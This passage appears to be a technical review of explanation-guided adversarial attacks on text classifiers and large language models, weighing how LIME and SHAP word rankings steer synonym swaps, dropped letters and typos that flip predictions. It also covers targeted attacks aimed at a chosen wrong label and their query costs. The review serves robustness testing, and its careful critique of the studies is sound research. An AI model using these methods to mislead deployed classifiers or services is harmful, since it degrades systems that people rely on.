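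Gniewkowski ran one test that isolates the effect of the pooled ranking. On AG News, he removed the ranking from the synonym attack, so that the program could try any word except names. The success rate rose from 2.27% to 9.13%, and the running time rose from 128 minutes to 333. Using the ranking therefore cut the running time by 62% and the number of successes by three quarters. His timings show that the pooled attack was faster than existing tools only on AG News and Wiki_PL, although he writes that it was faster on most datasets. On the other three, TextFooler finished in two to seven minutes, and every pooled version took longer.

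News topics depend heavily on names, which may be why the pooled attack did so badly on AG News. The highest-scoring words for world news included "nairobi", "nepal" and "jakarta", and about half of TextFooler's successes on AG News involved changing a name. The pooled attack did no better when Gniewkowski let it delete names or drop letters from them. He blames the lack of names in WordNet, but neither change uses WordNet. A more likely reason is that each name appears in few texts, so a ranking built from 760 texts has no score for most of the names in the other 6,840.

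### Pooled or per-text rankings

The main advantage of pooling explanations is that it takes fewer model calls. In Gniewkowski's set-up, the tester explains one text for every nine attacked. With LIME's default of 5,000 masked copies per text, explaining the 760 AG News texts would take 3.8 million calls, while explaining each attacked text separately would take 34.2 million. Later texts need no further explanations, so a developer could rerun the test every day on new data. However, the ranking goes out of date if the model is retrained.

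XAI-Attack saves fewer model calls. It explains only the errors if the tester skips the indicator filter, and otherwise explains the correct predictions too. Either way, it must then try each candidate word on the correctly classified texts, which takes 600,000 more calls for 100 words and 6,000 texts. A developer testing a model on their own machine can run that many, but someone attacking a paid service probably can't afford to.

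Pooled rankings lose the context of each word. If "like" supports a positive label in half the texts and a negative one in the other half, its average may be near zero even though it determines many individual predictions. Averages are also unreliable for rare words. The pooled ranking for science and technology news put "foxes" second, possibly because of a single article. A per-text ranking avoids both problems, and Gniewkowski suggests that it would have worked better on AG News.

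The ranking is less effective on new texts. In a later experiment that also covered GPT-4o-mini, Gniewkowski dropped letters from highly ranked words in Wiki_PL. This misled BERT on 20% of the texts used to build the ranking but only 10.9% of the others. The first group was small, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

However, a person can look for shortcuts by reading a pooled list, an advantage no single explanation offers. Gniewkowski did this for a classifier that detects attacks in web requests. The word "cache" ranked seventh in the pooled SHAP list, although it has no inherent connection to attacks. After he retrained the model's text representations, database commands such as "SELECT" and "WHERE" rose towards the top, which makes sense for attacks that insert commands into a request, but "cache" was still on the list. He proposes keeping a list of words like "cache", masking them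 during training and then repeating the audit.

Reading the list requires judgement, because most of the highly ranked words are relevant to the label. The top words for sports news, for example, were "baseball", "football" and "hockey". An attack that deletes them may only be removing the evidence for the right answer, but a model that changes its answer when someone adds "strain" to a favourable review has clearly made a mistake.

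## Does the method work on large language models?

Testers have misled large language models by altering words that LIME or SHAP ranked highly. But the main trials do not clearly compare this with altering random words on the same models, so most of the evidence that the ranking itself helps still comes from small classifiers.

LIME and SHAP need a number for every masked copy of the input. Unlike a classifier, a large language model replies with text, and many services don't return the probabilities behind it, so the tester first has to decide how to turn an answer into a number. The model may also word the same answer differently each time, and the prompt is often much longer than a film review.

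### Turning an answer into a number

The method is easy to apply to large language models for classification. If the prompt asks for a single word or digit, the tester can use the probability the model assigns to that token. If the service doesn't return the probabilities, the tester can code the labels as 1 and 0, as in any label-only test. The same coding works for questions with a short known answer.

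A summary has no single token to score. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, describe two ways to handle longer answers. The first uses probabilities. The model answers the full prompt once, and the tester keeps that answer fixed. For each masked copy x, the tester then computes how probable the model finds the original answer, token by token:

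S(x) = (1/ℓ) Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Here y₁ to y_ℓ are the tokens of the original answer. Suppose the answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 under the full prompt. The score is (log 0.9 + log 0.8) / 2 = −0.16. If masking a word lowers the second probability to 0.2, the score falls to −0.86. The model writes no new text for the masked copies, so random variation in wording doesn't affect the score. But the service must return probabilities for an answer that the tester supplies, and a list of the most likely next tokens may not include that answer's tokens.

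The second way needs only the model's text output. The model answers every masked copy, and a separate program measures how similar each answer is to the original answer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried several similarity measures, and the choice affected the ranking: on news summaries, the rankings from two of the measures had a correlation of 0.75. The researchers recommend the probability score where it is available. Among the measures that need only text, BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts through their BERT vectors, came closest to the probability score.

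*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) uses a simpler measure, the cosine similarity of the answers' TF-IDF vectors. This measure responds to wording more than to meaning. With every word weighted equally, the answer "It was a success" has a similarity of 0.89 to "It was not a success" but only 0.25 to "Yes, audiences loved it". A tester who used low similarity to find wrong answers would pick the answer that agrees with the original over the one that contradicts it.

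Horovicz and Goldshmidt checked their method by inserting random words into prompts. The original words scored 0.033 higher on average than the inserted ones, compared with a gap of 0.017 when they assigned scores at random. Random scores don't depend on which words were inserted, so about half of the measured gap could be noise or a side effect of the averaging.

*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) uses a method closer to LIME. It fits a weighted linear surrogate to the distance between each new answer and the original, measured by how far the word vectors of one text must move to match those of the other. If 1 marks a word that is still present, as in LIME, an influential word gets a negative coefficient because keeping it reduces the distance. A tester who picks the largest positive coefficients would therefore choose the wrong words.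 The distance also doesn't show how the answer changed, so a large value may mean that the answer became wrong, more detailed or merely longer.

Dehghani and colleagues applied gSMILE to GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, Claude 2.1 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to explain the models' answers. They did not use the scores to choose perturbations for testing. A follow-up, *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026), lists sensitivity to the prompt, hallucinated content and computational demands as remaining limitations.

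### Answers that vary between runs

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability. A tester can often reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but even the lowest setting does not always guarantee identical answers.

Variation between runs adds noise to the ranking. If the model labels a masked copy positive in 80% of runs, a single run gives either 1 or 0. The average of ten runs still has a standard error of 13 percentage points, which is larger than many LIME coefficients.

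Random variation between runs can create false failures. Suppose a model gives the right label in 90% of runs, and a tester tries ten altered prompts that don't affect its accuracy. The chance of at least one wrong label is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The tester should therefore run the unaltered prompt as many times as the altered ones, and rerun any apparent failure before recording it.

### The query cost of a 200-word prompt

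The table shows how many model calls are needed to rank the words in a 200-word prompt with ten sentences of equal length, excluding calls on the unaltered prompt.

| Ranking method | Calls, one run each | Calls, five runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, one word at a time | 200 | 1,000 |
| LIME, ten masked copies per word | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| LIME, default of 5,000 masked copies | 5,000 | 25,000 |
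| Deletion, sentences first | 58 | 290 |
| LIME, sentences first, ten copies per unit | 580 | 2,900 |

The last two rows follow an approach by Monteiro Paes and colleagues. The tester first ranks the ten sentences, then splits the top two into words and keeps the other eight whole. The second round has 48 units (40 words and eight sentences), and the ten from the first round bring the total to 58. This saves work, but if two sentences each contain enough evidence for the answer, deleting either one changes nothing and both may rank low, just as "great" and "wonderful" did.

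Trying ten replacements for each of the ten top words takes 100 calls. Ranking the words with LIME's default number of samples would take 50 times as many calls as the search it is meant to shorten. Costs also rise with the length of the answers, because most services charge for generated text. The tester can save some calls by masking only the part of the prompt under test, not the instructions.

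Shapley values are even harder to estimate at this length. TokenSHAP deletes each token in turn and also tests a random sample of other combinations, sized as a fixed share of all possible combinations. In Horovicz and Goldshmidt's tests, the extra combinations improved on single deletions only when the share reached 40%. At that share, a 20-token prompt requires about 419,000 model calls, and a 200-token prompt requires too many to run.

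The printed algorithm also takes the minimum of two numbers where it almost certainly should take the maximum. A program that follows it literally draws no random combinations, so TokenSHAP ranks the tokens exactly as deletion would.

### Removing the top-ranked parts of a prompt

Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed up to 20% of a text's tokens, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how far the output score moved. In the table, a higher figure means that the removed tokens mattered more.

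| Task | Model | Output score | LIME variant | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, XSUM news | DistilBart | Probability | 14.7 | 14.1 |
| Summaries, CNN/Daily Mail | DistilBart | Probability | 13.5 | 13.2 |
| Questions, SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | Probability | 61.2 | 59.9 |
| Summaries, XSUM news | Flan-UL2 | Text only | 21.3 | 18.4 |
| Summaries, CNN/Daily Mail | Flan-UL2 | Text only | 31.7 | 28.3 |

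The LIME variant beat deletion by 2% to 4% when probabilities were available, and by 12% to 16% when only text was available. LIME seems to be more useful when probabilities are unavailable, as it was for small classifiers. However, Flan-UL2 has 20 billion parameters and the other two models have fewer than one billion, so model size could also explain the difference. The experiment did not include a random ranking for comparison.

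Removing the main facts from a source does not test a summarizer's robustness, because the summary ought to change. To find an error, the tester would have to reword those facts without changing their meaning and then check whether the summary is still accurate.

### GPT-4o-mini and OpenChat

Gniewkowski, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Language Deception*, used SHAP scores from language models to choose such rewordings. They attacked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and OpenChat, an openly available one, on the task of sorting texts into four topics without training examples. In the prompt, they described the topics, numbered them 0 to 3 and asked for a single digit, so each topic's probability was the probability of one token.

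The program computed SHAP values by changing the text, but not the instructions, and reading the probabilities of the answer tokens through OpenAI's interface. It ignored any answer that was not a listed digit. The researchers generated explanations for 100 English AG News texts and 40 Polish Wikipedia texts. They then ran Gniewkowski's pooled attack on the remaining texts, using synonyms or dropped letters and the same sentence-similarity filter.

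The paper gives the chance of dropping a letter as 0.4%. At that rate, a ten-letter word would lose a letter only about 4% of the time, so the intended value is probably 0.4 (40%).

These are the attack success rates. "Ranking texts" are the ones that supplied the SHAP values.

| Texts | Change | BERT | OpenChat | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 6,840 new texts | synonyms | 2.27% | 7.44% | 7.65% |
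| AG News, 6,840 new texts | dropped letters | 2.99% | 7.85% | 7.69% |
| AG News, 100 ranking texts | synonyms | 4% | 10% | 11% |
| AG News, 100 ranking texts | dropped letters | 2% | 10% | 13% |
| Polish Wikipedia, 358 new texts | synonyms | 1.68% | 0% | 0.28% |
| Polish Wikipedia, 358 new texts | dropped letters | 10.89% | 0.28% | 0.84% |
| Polish Wikipedia, 40 ranking texts | synonyms | 5% | 7.5% | 5% |
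| Polish Wikipedia, 40 ranking texts | dropped letters | 20% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

On AG News, synonyms misled GPT-4o-mini more than three times as often as BERT. This doesn't mean that large models are more fragile in general, because BERT had trained on 120,000 AG News texts and classified 95% of them correctly, whereas the two language models had only the prompt and reached 85%. A model that is less certain of the categories will have more texts close to the border between two of them, where a synonym can more easily change the classification.

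The percentages seem to be shares of all test texts, including those the model misclassified before any change. Counting only the texts each model classified correctly at first, the rate rises to about 9.0% for GPT-4o-mini and 2.4% for BERT.

Some of the flips may not be errors. In the printed example, New York court referees recommend that "the state" pay an additional $14 billion for city schools. Replacing "state" with "commonwealth" changed the predicted category from world news to business, but neither category clearly fits a story about school funding.

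On the Polish texts, one synonym attack in 358 succeeded against GPT-4o-mini. Gniewkowski and colleagues attribute this to the model's high confidence and suggest that its training data included the Wikipedia articles. Length is another likely reason, since the Polish texts average 186 words, compared with 38 for the AG News texts, and changing one word in a long article leaves plenty of evidence for its topic. The results therefore provide little evidence about the effect of the Polish language itself.

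### Steering the error towards one class

The main novelty of the study is a ranking that aims at a chosen wrong label. To move a text from class A to class B, the program computes for each word w

ΔS(w) = S_A(w) − S_B(w)

where S_A and S_B are the word's average SHAP scores for the two classes. It alters the words with the largest differences first. "State" scored 0.021 for world news and −0.019 for business, a difference of 0.040, which put it at the top for that text.

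The researchers compared this with the ordinary attack by counting how often each attack changed the classification of AG News texts from one class to each of the other three. The figures are averages over the three target classes.

| Model | Change | Difference ranking | Ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | synonyms | 2.34% | 0.74% |
| BERT | dropped letters | 2.98% | 1.25% |
| OpenChat | synonyms | 2.61% | 2.65% |
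| OpenChat | dropped letters | 3.16% | 3.00% |
| GPT-4o-mini | synonyms | 3.04% | 2.52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | dropped letters | 3.19% | 2.88% |

Targeted attacks were more effective than ordinary ones against BERT but showed almost no average gain against the large language models, although Gniewkowski and colleagues conclude that targeted attacks are more effective in general. For GPT-4o-mini, the gain with synonyms came entirely from one target class, where successes rose from about 20 to 51 out of about 1,710 texts. For the other two classes, the ordinary attack did slightly better. On the Polish texts, neither attack ever changed GPT-4o-mini's prediction to the chosen class.

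The comparison may also favour the targeted attack, because it tried each text three times, once per target. With an ordinary attack that stops at the first flip, each text can count towards only one class.

The study has no random-word control. According to its conclusion, a brute-force search can produce up to 500 times as many candidates for a similar success rate, but its tables contain no brute-force results. In Gniewkowski's separate experiment with BERT on AG News, however, the synonym attack's success rate was about four times as high without the ranking. The GPT-4o-mini results therefore show that the procedure finds some failures, but not whether choosing words at random would have found as many.

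### Ranking the words on a smaller model

A tester can avoid running explanations on a large model by ranking the words with a small one. In *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025) trained a Polish RoBERTa classifier on each task, ranked words by their SHAP values for that classifier, and altered the one to ten highest-ranked words. They then gave the altered texts to three language models with seven or eight billion parameters. The ranking required no calls to those models.

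The table shows each model's accuracy on the original texts, followed by the share of its correct answers that typing errors made wrong. The typing errors replaced letters with adjacent ones on the keyboard. Each share is an average over the different numbers of altered words.

| Task | Bielik v1 | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive contract clauses | 54%, 28.5% | 54%, 7.6% | 45%, 33.3% |
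| Shop reviews, five grades | 50%, 19.6% | 49%, 17.5% | 47%, 34.6% |
| Cyberbullying | 65%, 45.2% | 82%, 34.8% | 87%, 14.8% |
| Medical and hotel reviews | 40%, 30.2% | 68%, 2.8% | 69%, 5.1% |
| Product and university reviews | 33%, 43.2% | 66%, 7.5% | 67%, 13.7% |

Many of the high rates come from models that could barely do the task. Llama's 45% accuracy on the two-class contract clauses is below chance. Dropping Polish accent marks, a much milder change, still overturned 21.9% of its correct answers on these clauses. On cyberbullying, none of the three models did clearly better than a classifier that gave every message the same label, which scored 86.6%. On the last two tasks, where Mistral and Llama performed reasonably well, typing errors misled them in about 3% to 14% of cases.

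These rates are still much higher than GPT-4o-mini's on Polish Wikipedia. The models differ, the tasks are harder, and Chrabąszcz and colleagues altered up to ten words without the sentence-similarity filter. They acknowledge that their changes could make important passages hard for people to understand. They also don't report how often the models change their answers when the text stays the same.

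The experiments on the small classifiers do include a random-word control. SHAP found more failures than any other ranking at every number of altered words, while two gradient methods did about as well as random choice. According to an appendix, targeting important words beats random choice on "language models", but it is unclear whether this includes the three large ones. The main results don't show whether a word that matters to RoBERTa also matters to Llama, which is the central question.

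*PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) keeps the tested model but removes the need for masked copies of each text. It trains a small network once to predict LIME or SHAP scores from the model's internal word vectors. The network's scores agreed with those of LIME and SHAP more than 92% of the time, and removing its top words lowered classification accuracy about as much as removing theirs. The tester needs the word vectors, so the method is unsuitable for services that return only text. Mihaila and colleagues instead use language models to write the altered texts that LIME learns from.

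### LimeAttack on GPT-3 and ChatGPT

The first trials of LIME-guided attacks on large language models used systems that are now several generations old. Zhu and colleagues ran LimeAttack, their label-only method, on 100 short film reviews, with at most 100 calls per review. They prompted the model to answer with one word, "positive" or "negative".

| Model | Accuracy before the attack | Attack success rate |
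|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large | 93% | 28% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) | 92% | 25% |
| BART-Large | 87% | 42% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 82% | 61% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 79% | 52% |

The more accurate models tended to resist the perturbations better. Flan-T5 was about as resistant as ChatGPT despite having only 780 million parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern. Because the sample was only 100 reviews, ChatGPT's true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%.

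The paper's formula for the success rate also counts as successes the reviews that a model misclassifies before the attack. If the figures follow this formula exactly, the attack caused 17 of ChatGPT's 25 failures and 43 of GPT-3's 61. Zhu and colleagues compared LIME with random word selection only on BERT, where LIME did better, so their results don't show how much LIME's ranking contributed to the attack on the larger models.

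A second trial tested whether attacks on BERT transfer to ChatGPT. The researchers entered 20 altered reviews from each of five attack methods into ChatGPT. Its answer changed for four reviews each from LimeAttack, LeapAttack and TextHacker, and for two each from the other two methods. Zhu and colleagues report a higher success rate for LimeAttack, but it tied with two other methods, and a single review changes the rate by five percentage points. If ChatGPT's answers varied between runs, that variation could account for much of the result.

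### Models and tasks without results

The newest models tested with these attacks are GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, both from July 2024. None of the studies covers the current flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The older results can't be assumed to apply to those models, because a model that classifies film reviews or news more reliably may have far fewer texts near its decision boundary. The older results may also miss new kinds of failure on longer and harder tasks.

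The method is also harder to apply to models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering, because the probability of the final label depends on the reasoning the model writes in that run. A label with a probability of 0.99 in one run could be less likely than another label in the next, so the tester would have to average over many complete answers for every masked copy.

All of the attacks involve classification. For summaries and open-ended answers, researchers have used the scores to explain outputs or remove parts of the input, but none of these studies uses them to choose rewordings that should leave the correct answer unchanged.

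## How reliable is LIME's ranking?

LIME can put the wrong words at the top of its ranking for four separate reasons:

- Random variation. LIME draws its masked copies at random, so two runs on the same text can rank the words differently.
- Sensitivity to small changes. The ranking can shift when one word of the text changes, even if the meaning and the predicted label stay the same.
- Unnatural text. The masked copies are unlike anything in the model's training data, so its scores on them may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary sentences.
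- The linear fit. The surrogate model gives each word one fixed effect and misses interactions between words.

Random variation and sensitivity to small changes are problems of stability, which is how little an explanation changes when someone reruns LIME or slightly alters the input. Unnatural text and the linear fit are problems of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model relied on. A stable ranking can still be wrong, so getting the same ranking from repeated runs does not prove that LIME found the words the model relied on.

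### Variation between runs

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured how much LIME's explanations vary when the text and the model stay the same. They used BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT classifiers on IMDB film reviews (230 tokens on average), descriptions of medical symptoms (29 tokens) and posts from a gender-bias dataset (11 tokens).

Researchers used LIME to explain symptom descriptions, posts and film reviews with its default of 5,000 masked copies of each text, and again with other numbers between 1,000 and 7,000. On average, the new explanation was 84% similar to the default one for the symptom descriptions, 82% for the posts and 71.5% for the film reviews. Longer texts need more copies because they have more coefficients to estimate. Explanations of the film reviews, the longest texts, were erratic below about 4,000 copies, while those of the shorter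 texts became stable with fewer.

These figures mix the effect of changing the number of copies with the effect of a new random draw. For their main experiments, Burger and colleagues chose a large enough number of copies for each dataset (4,500, 2,500 and 1,500) and included a baseline that reran LIME on unchanged text. Averaged over the three models, a rerun kept 83% of the top five words of a film review, so 17% dropped out by chance alone.

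Using more copies reduces this variation, because the random error in a coefficient is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies. In the "contrived situations" review, the invented coefficients were 0.24 for "contrived" and 0.17 for "estranged". Suppose each word is missing from half the copies, all copies have equal weight, and the model's scores typically differ from the surrogate's by 0.2. With 100 copies, each coefficient has a standard error of 0.04, and there is an 11% chance that a run ranks "estranged" above "contrived". With 5,000 copies, the standard error is below 0.006 and the chance of that reversal is negligible.

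A tester who plans to change both words can ignore a swap in their order. It would be worse if a weak word such as "situations", with a weight of 0.02, displaced "estranged", but the chance of that is below 1% even with 100 copies.

Generating more perturbed samples can't correct for poorly chosen LIME parameters. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that the coefficients for tabular data approach fixed values as the number of samples grows, and Mardaoui and Garreau proved a similar result for text. Those values may still be misleading, since Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) found in *Explaining the Explainer* that poor parameter choices can make LIME miss important features altogether.

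### Small changes to the text

Most searches rank the words once, on the original text, and then replace several of them. Each replacement may change the best order for the remaining words, so a tester needs to know how much a small edit shifts the ranking.

Burger and colleagues compared LIME's top words before and after editing at most 10% of a text, or up to three words in short texts. They made some edits at random and used a search to find others that shifted the ranking most. The search kept the predicted label the same and did not edit the original top words. The table gives the share of top words that stayed at the top, averaged over the three models.

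| Texts | Top words compared | No edit | Random edits | Searched edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5 | 83% | 81% | 73% |
| Symptom descriptions | 3 | 83% | 81% | 71% |
| Gender-bias posts | 2 | 90% | 75% | 73% |

On the film reviews and symptom descriptions, random edits changed LIME's ranking little more than rerunning LIME on the unchanged text did. They changed it more on the posts, where three edits alter more than a quarter of an average text. A robustness search's edits are neither random nor aimed at the explanation, so their effect on the ranking could fall between the effects of those two kinds of edit. It could also be larger than both, because the search deliberately changes the words LIME ranks highest.

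The searched edits look more damaging when measured by how many places the top words moved. For film reviews, this rose from 5.5 with no edit to 11.5 with them. Burger and colleagues report an average increase of 128% across all models and datasets, although the share of top words kept fell by only about 15%.

Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) found less stability in an earlier study, *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*. They randomly swapped words in short film reviews for similar ones and compared LIME's rankings before and after. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.72 to 0.79 when they changed up to 10% of the words, and 0.24 to 0.54 when they changed 40% to 50%. However, they used only 500 masked copies, which Burger and colleagues say greatly overestimates LIME's instability. The study also didn't include a rerun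 on unchanged text, so its figures don't separate the effect of the edits from random variation.

A shift in LIME's ranking can reflect a real change in the model's behaviour rather than an error. In an example from Burger, Walter and Le (2024), *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, replacing "play tennis" with "toy tennis" in a post about dogs moved "tennis" from seventh place to first. "Toy tennis" is not a natural paraphrase, and the model may have processed it differently. In the experiments by Sinha and colleagues, DistilBERT's average confidence on short film reviews fell from 0.97 to 0.82 after four swaps, so a faithful explanation ought to change as well. RoBERTa's confidence stayed at 0.98, which makes the shifts in its explanations harder to attribute to a change in the model's behaviour.

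Two studies found similar problems with other explanation methods, though neither tested LIME. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) found that small word substitutions substantially changed gradient-based and attention-based explanations across five datasets and six model designs. *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues, 2022) tested Integrated Gradients, a method that needs access to the model's internals, on 872 short reviews of films. Misspellings changed the explanation substantially in 86% of cases and synonyms in 67%. The misspellings altered the word with the highest score, so some change was to be expected.

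Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* for dividing the change in the explanation by the size of the change in the text. By this measure, the same shift in the explanation counts as worse after a barely noticeable edit than after an obvious one.

### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

Studies of stability have to measure how similar two rankings are, and common measures disagree widely. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a patient's description of heartburn is edited to replace "lot" with "lots" and "vomit" with "puked". "Heartburn" still ranks first after the edits, and "puked" replaces "vomit" in third place. The similarity of the two explanations ranges from 0.10 to 0.90, depending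 on the measure.

In the same study, Burger and colleagues counted how often small edits could push the similarity between the two word lists below a threshold. At a 50% threshold on the symptom descriptions, the edits succeeded for 98% of texts under the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two lists. Under rank-biased overlap (RBO), which gives more weight to the top of the list, they succeeded for 8% to 24%. When the researchers gave partial credit for synonyms, the Jaccard figure fell to 8%, so much of the apparent instability came from treating words like "puked" and "vomit" as unrelated.

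Kendall's tau gave a rate of 100%, and Burger and colleagues consider the measure unsuitable. But the formula they print counts the positions at which the two lists differ, whereas the standard measure counts pairs of words whose order has changed. If one new word enters at the top and pushes every other word down a place, the printed formula gives no agreement. The result is therefore weak evidence against the standard measure.

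They favour RBO, defined as

RBO = (1 − p) Σ pᵈ⁻¹ · |A_d ∩ B_d| / d

where A_d and B_d are the top d words of the two rankings, the sum runs over all depths d, and p is a number between 0 and 1. A small p concentrates the weight on the top few words. If two long rankings differ only in the order of their top two words, RBO equals p, so the similarity is just 0.5 when p is 0.5.

That makes RBO a doubtful guide for choosing perturbations. If the top two words swap places, a tester who will change both is unaffected. Swapping the fifth and sixth words lowers RBO by only 0.006 at the same setting, but a tester who can change only five words then misses one of the intended targets. A simpler measure, and one closer to what the tester needs, is the share of words that two top-k lists have in common, where k is the number of words the test may change.

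### Text the model never saw

On average, LIME's masked copies are missing more than half their words. Mihaila and colleagues give the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad". Training on complete sentences doesn't teach a classifier to score such fragments sensibly, but LIME fits its surrogate to those scores.

The damage from removing words depends on the task. "Movie bad" is still plainly negative, so a sentiment classifier may handle it well. But when a classifier judges whether a sentence is grammatical, removing random words from an ungrammatical sentence usually leaves it ungrammatical, so the masked copies contain little information about where the mistake was. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed in experiments on tabular data that a developer can build a model that behaves differently on an explanation method's altered inputs than on real ones.

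In January 2026, Mihaila and colleagues proposed LIME-LLM, which replaces words instead of removing them. For each explanation, it prompts a large language model for 20 versions of the text. Each version keeps some words unchanged and replaces the rest. Half the versions should preserve the predicted label, and the other half should push the prediction towards a different label, for example by replacing "terrible" with "great". The tested classifier scores all 20, and LIME-LLM fits a linear surrogate that gives more weight to versions closer to the original in wording and meaning.

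The experiment used BERT classifiers and 50 texts from each of three datasets: SST-2 (film reviews), HateXplain (hateful and offensive posts) and CoLA (ungrammatical sentences). The comparison included SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LLiMe, an earlier method in which a language model paraphrases the text freely. Mihaila and colleagues scored each method by ROC-AUC, the probability that a word people marked as important ranks above an unmarked one (0.5 for a random ranking).

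| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM's scores are 34%, 87% and 135% higher than LIME's, and 29%, 20% and 10% higher than SHAP's. SHAP also removes words in this experiment, so the broken text that results can't be the only reason for LIME's low scores.

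LIME's results on HateXplain and CoLA are far below 0.5, so its ranking was backwards. Reversing it would give 0.664 and 0.745, both higher than LIME-LLM's scores. Explaining the wrong label could produce this pattern. The LIME package explains label 1 unless the user asks for another, and Mihaila and colleagues report using its default parameters. In the usual numbering, label 1 means "normal" in HateXplain and "acceptable" in CoLA, and the experiment excluded both classes. On SST-2, half the texts belong to label 1, so the same mistake would give a score near 0.5. This explanation is a conjecture, but the experiment needs to be rerun with the right labels before anyone relies on the claimed gain of 34% to 135%.

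The experiment also measured agreement with people rather than faithfulness to the model. If a classifier wrongly relies on "strain", a faithful explanation should rank "strain" highly, but it would lose points because people would not mark that word. LIME-LLM has an advantage on this test because it is designed to replace strong sentiment words, and the language model has already learned which words people find positive or negative.

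The origin of the human marks is also unclear. The main text describes them as human annotations, but an appendix describes two people checking marks that a language model had produced for SST-2 and CoLA. If the appendix is right, language models helped produce both the explanations and the answers used to grade them.

LIME-LLM's score also depends on the language model it uses. On SST-2, it fell from 0.681 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.578 with GPT-4.1, well below Integrated Gradients. PR-AUC is more sensitive to errors near the top of the ranking, so it matters more to a tester who will change only a few words. On that measure, SHAP beat LIME-LLM on SST-2 by 0.455 to 0.425.

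LIME-LLM took 150 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 58 minutes to explain 150 texts, or about 23 seconds per text. Each call used an average of 844 input tokens and 1,806 output tokens. But LIME-LLM needs only 20 calls to the tested model, while LIME makes 5,000 by default. It could therefore save time when the tested model is slow or limits the number of calls.

Its replacements also resemble a robustness test more closely than deletions do. But half of them are meant to change the label, so they often change the correct answer too. Mihaila and colleagues did not use the rankings to choose perturbations, and they tested only short texts.

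### When words interact

A linear surrogate can rank words badly even with unlimited copies and sensible scores. Suppose a sentiment model gives the phrase "not good" a positive score of 0.10 and scores the other combinations as follows (the figures are invented). The last column comes from a linear fit that weights all four combinations equally.

| "not" | "good" | Model's positive score | Surrogate's score |
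|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| absent | present | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| present | absent | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| absent | absent | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The fit gives "good" a coefficient of +0.10 and "not" a coefficient of −0.50. According to the surrogate, "good" makes the phrase more positive, but deleting it from the actual phrase raises the model's score from 0.10 to 0.30. Measured by deletion, "good" lowers the score by 0.20 in this phrase, which is the opposite sign from LIME's coefficient.

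The disagreement arises because LIME averages a word's effect over contexts. "Good" raises the score by 0.40 when "not" is absent and lowers it by 0.20 when "not" is present, and the average of the two is +0.10. The text under test contains "not", so only the second effect applies to it.

The difference between LIME's and deletion's rankings affects which words a tester tries. For example, the model labels "not good" as negative, so the tester looks for words that support that label. Both methods rank "not" first. Deletion ranks "good" second, but LIME scores it as evidence against the label, so a program that used LIME's scores to select only supporting words would never change "good".

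LIME's coefficient for "good" depends on the kernel width. A very narrow kernel reproduces the deletion effect of −0.20. At the default width, "good" gets a coefficient of about +0.02 if the two words appear in a long text of otherwise neutral words. LIME would then rank it among the neutral words, although deleting it changes the score by 0.20.

Adding an interaction term to the surrogate solves the problem here. The surrogate then fits the model's scores exactly, with "good" adding 0.40, "not" subtracting 0.20 and the two together subtracting a further 0.60. A 12-word review has 66 pairs of words, though, so estimating every interaction is feasible with 5,000 copies but not with 100. Masking "not good" as a single unit requires fewer copies.

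### How much error a tester can tolerate

A poor ranking wastes queries on useless words, but it can't make a correct answer count as a failure. To record a failure, the tester has to run the model on the altered text, see a wrong label and confirm that the alteration hasn't changed the correct label, and none of these steps uses the ranking.

How much harm a ranking mistake does depends on the length of the text. Suppose a review has eight content words with ten candidate replacements each, and changing one particular word flips the label. The search needs at most 10 model calls if LIME ranks that word first, and at most 30 if LIME ranks it third. Even trying every candidate for every word takes only 80 calls, so a poor ranking does little harm in a text this short.

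With 100 content words, a search in random order would take 505 calls on average to finish testing the sensitive word. A ranking that places this word in the top 20 cuts the search to at most 200 calls. On long texts, a rough ranking can therefore save many calls if producing it doesn't take too many.

LIME's ranking needs to be more accurate when the rules allow few changes. If the test changes only the top two words and LIME ranks the sensitive word third, the model passes and looks more robust than it is. The ranking also needs to be more accurate if the tester wants to explain a failure. A report that a model "relies on 'estranged'" repeats any mistake LIME made, even if the failure is real.

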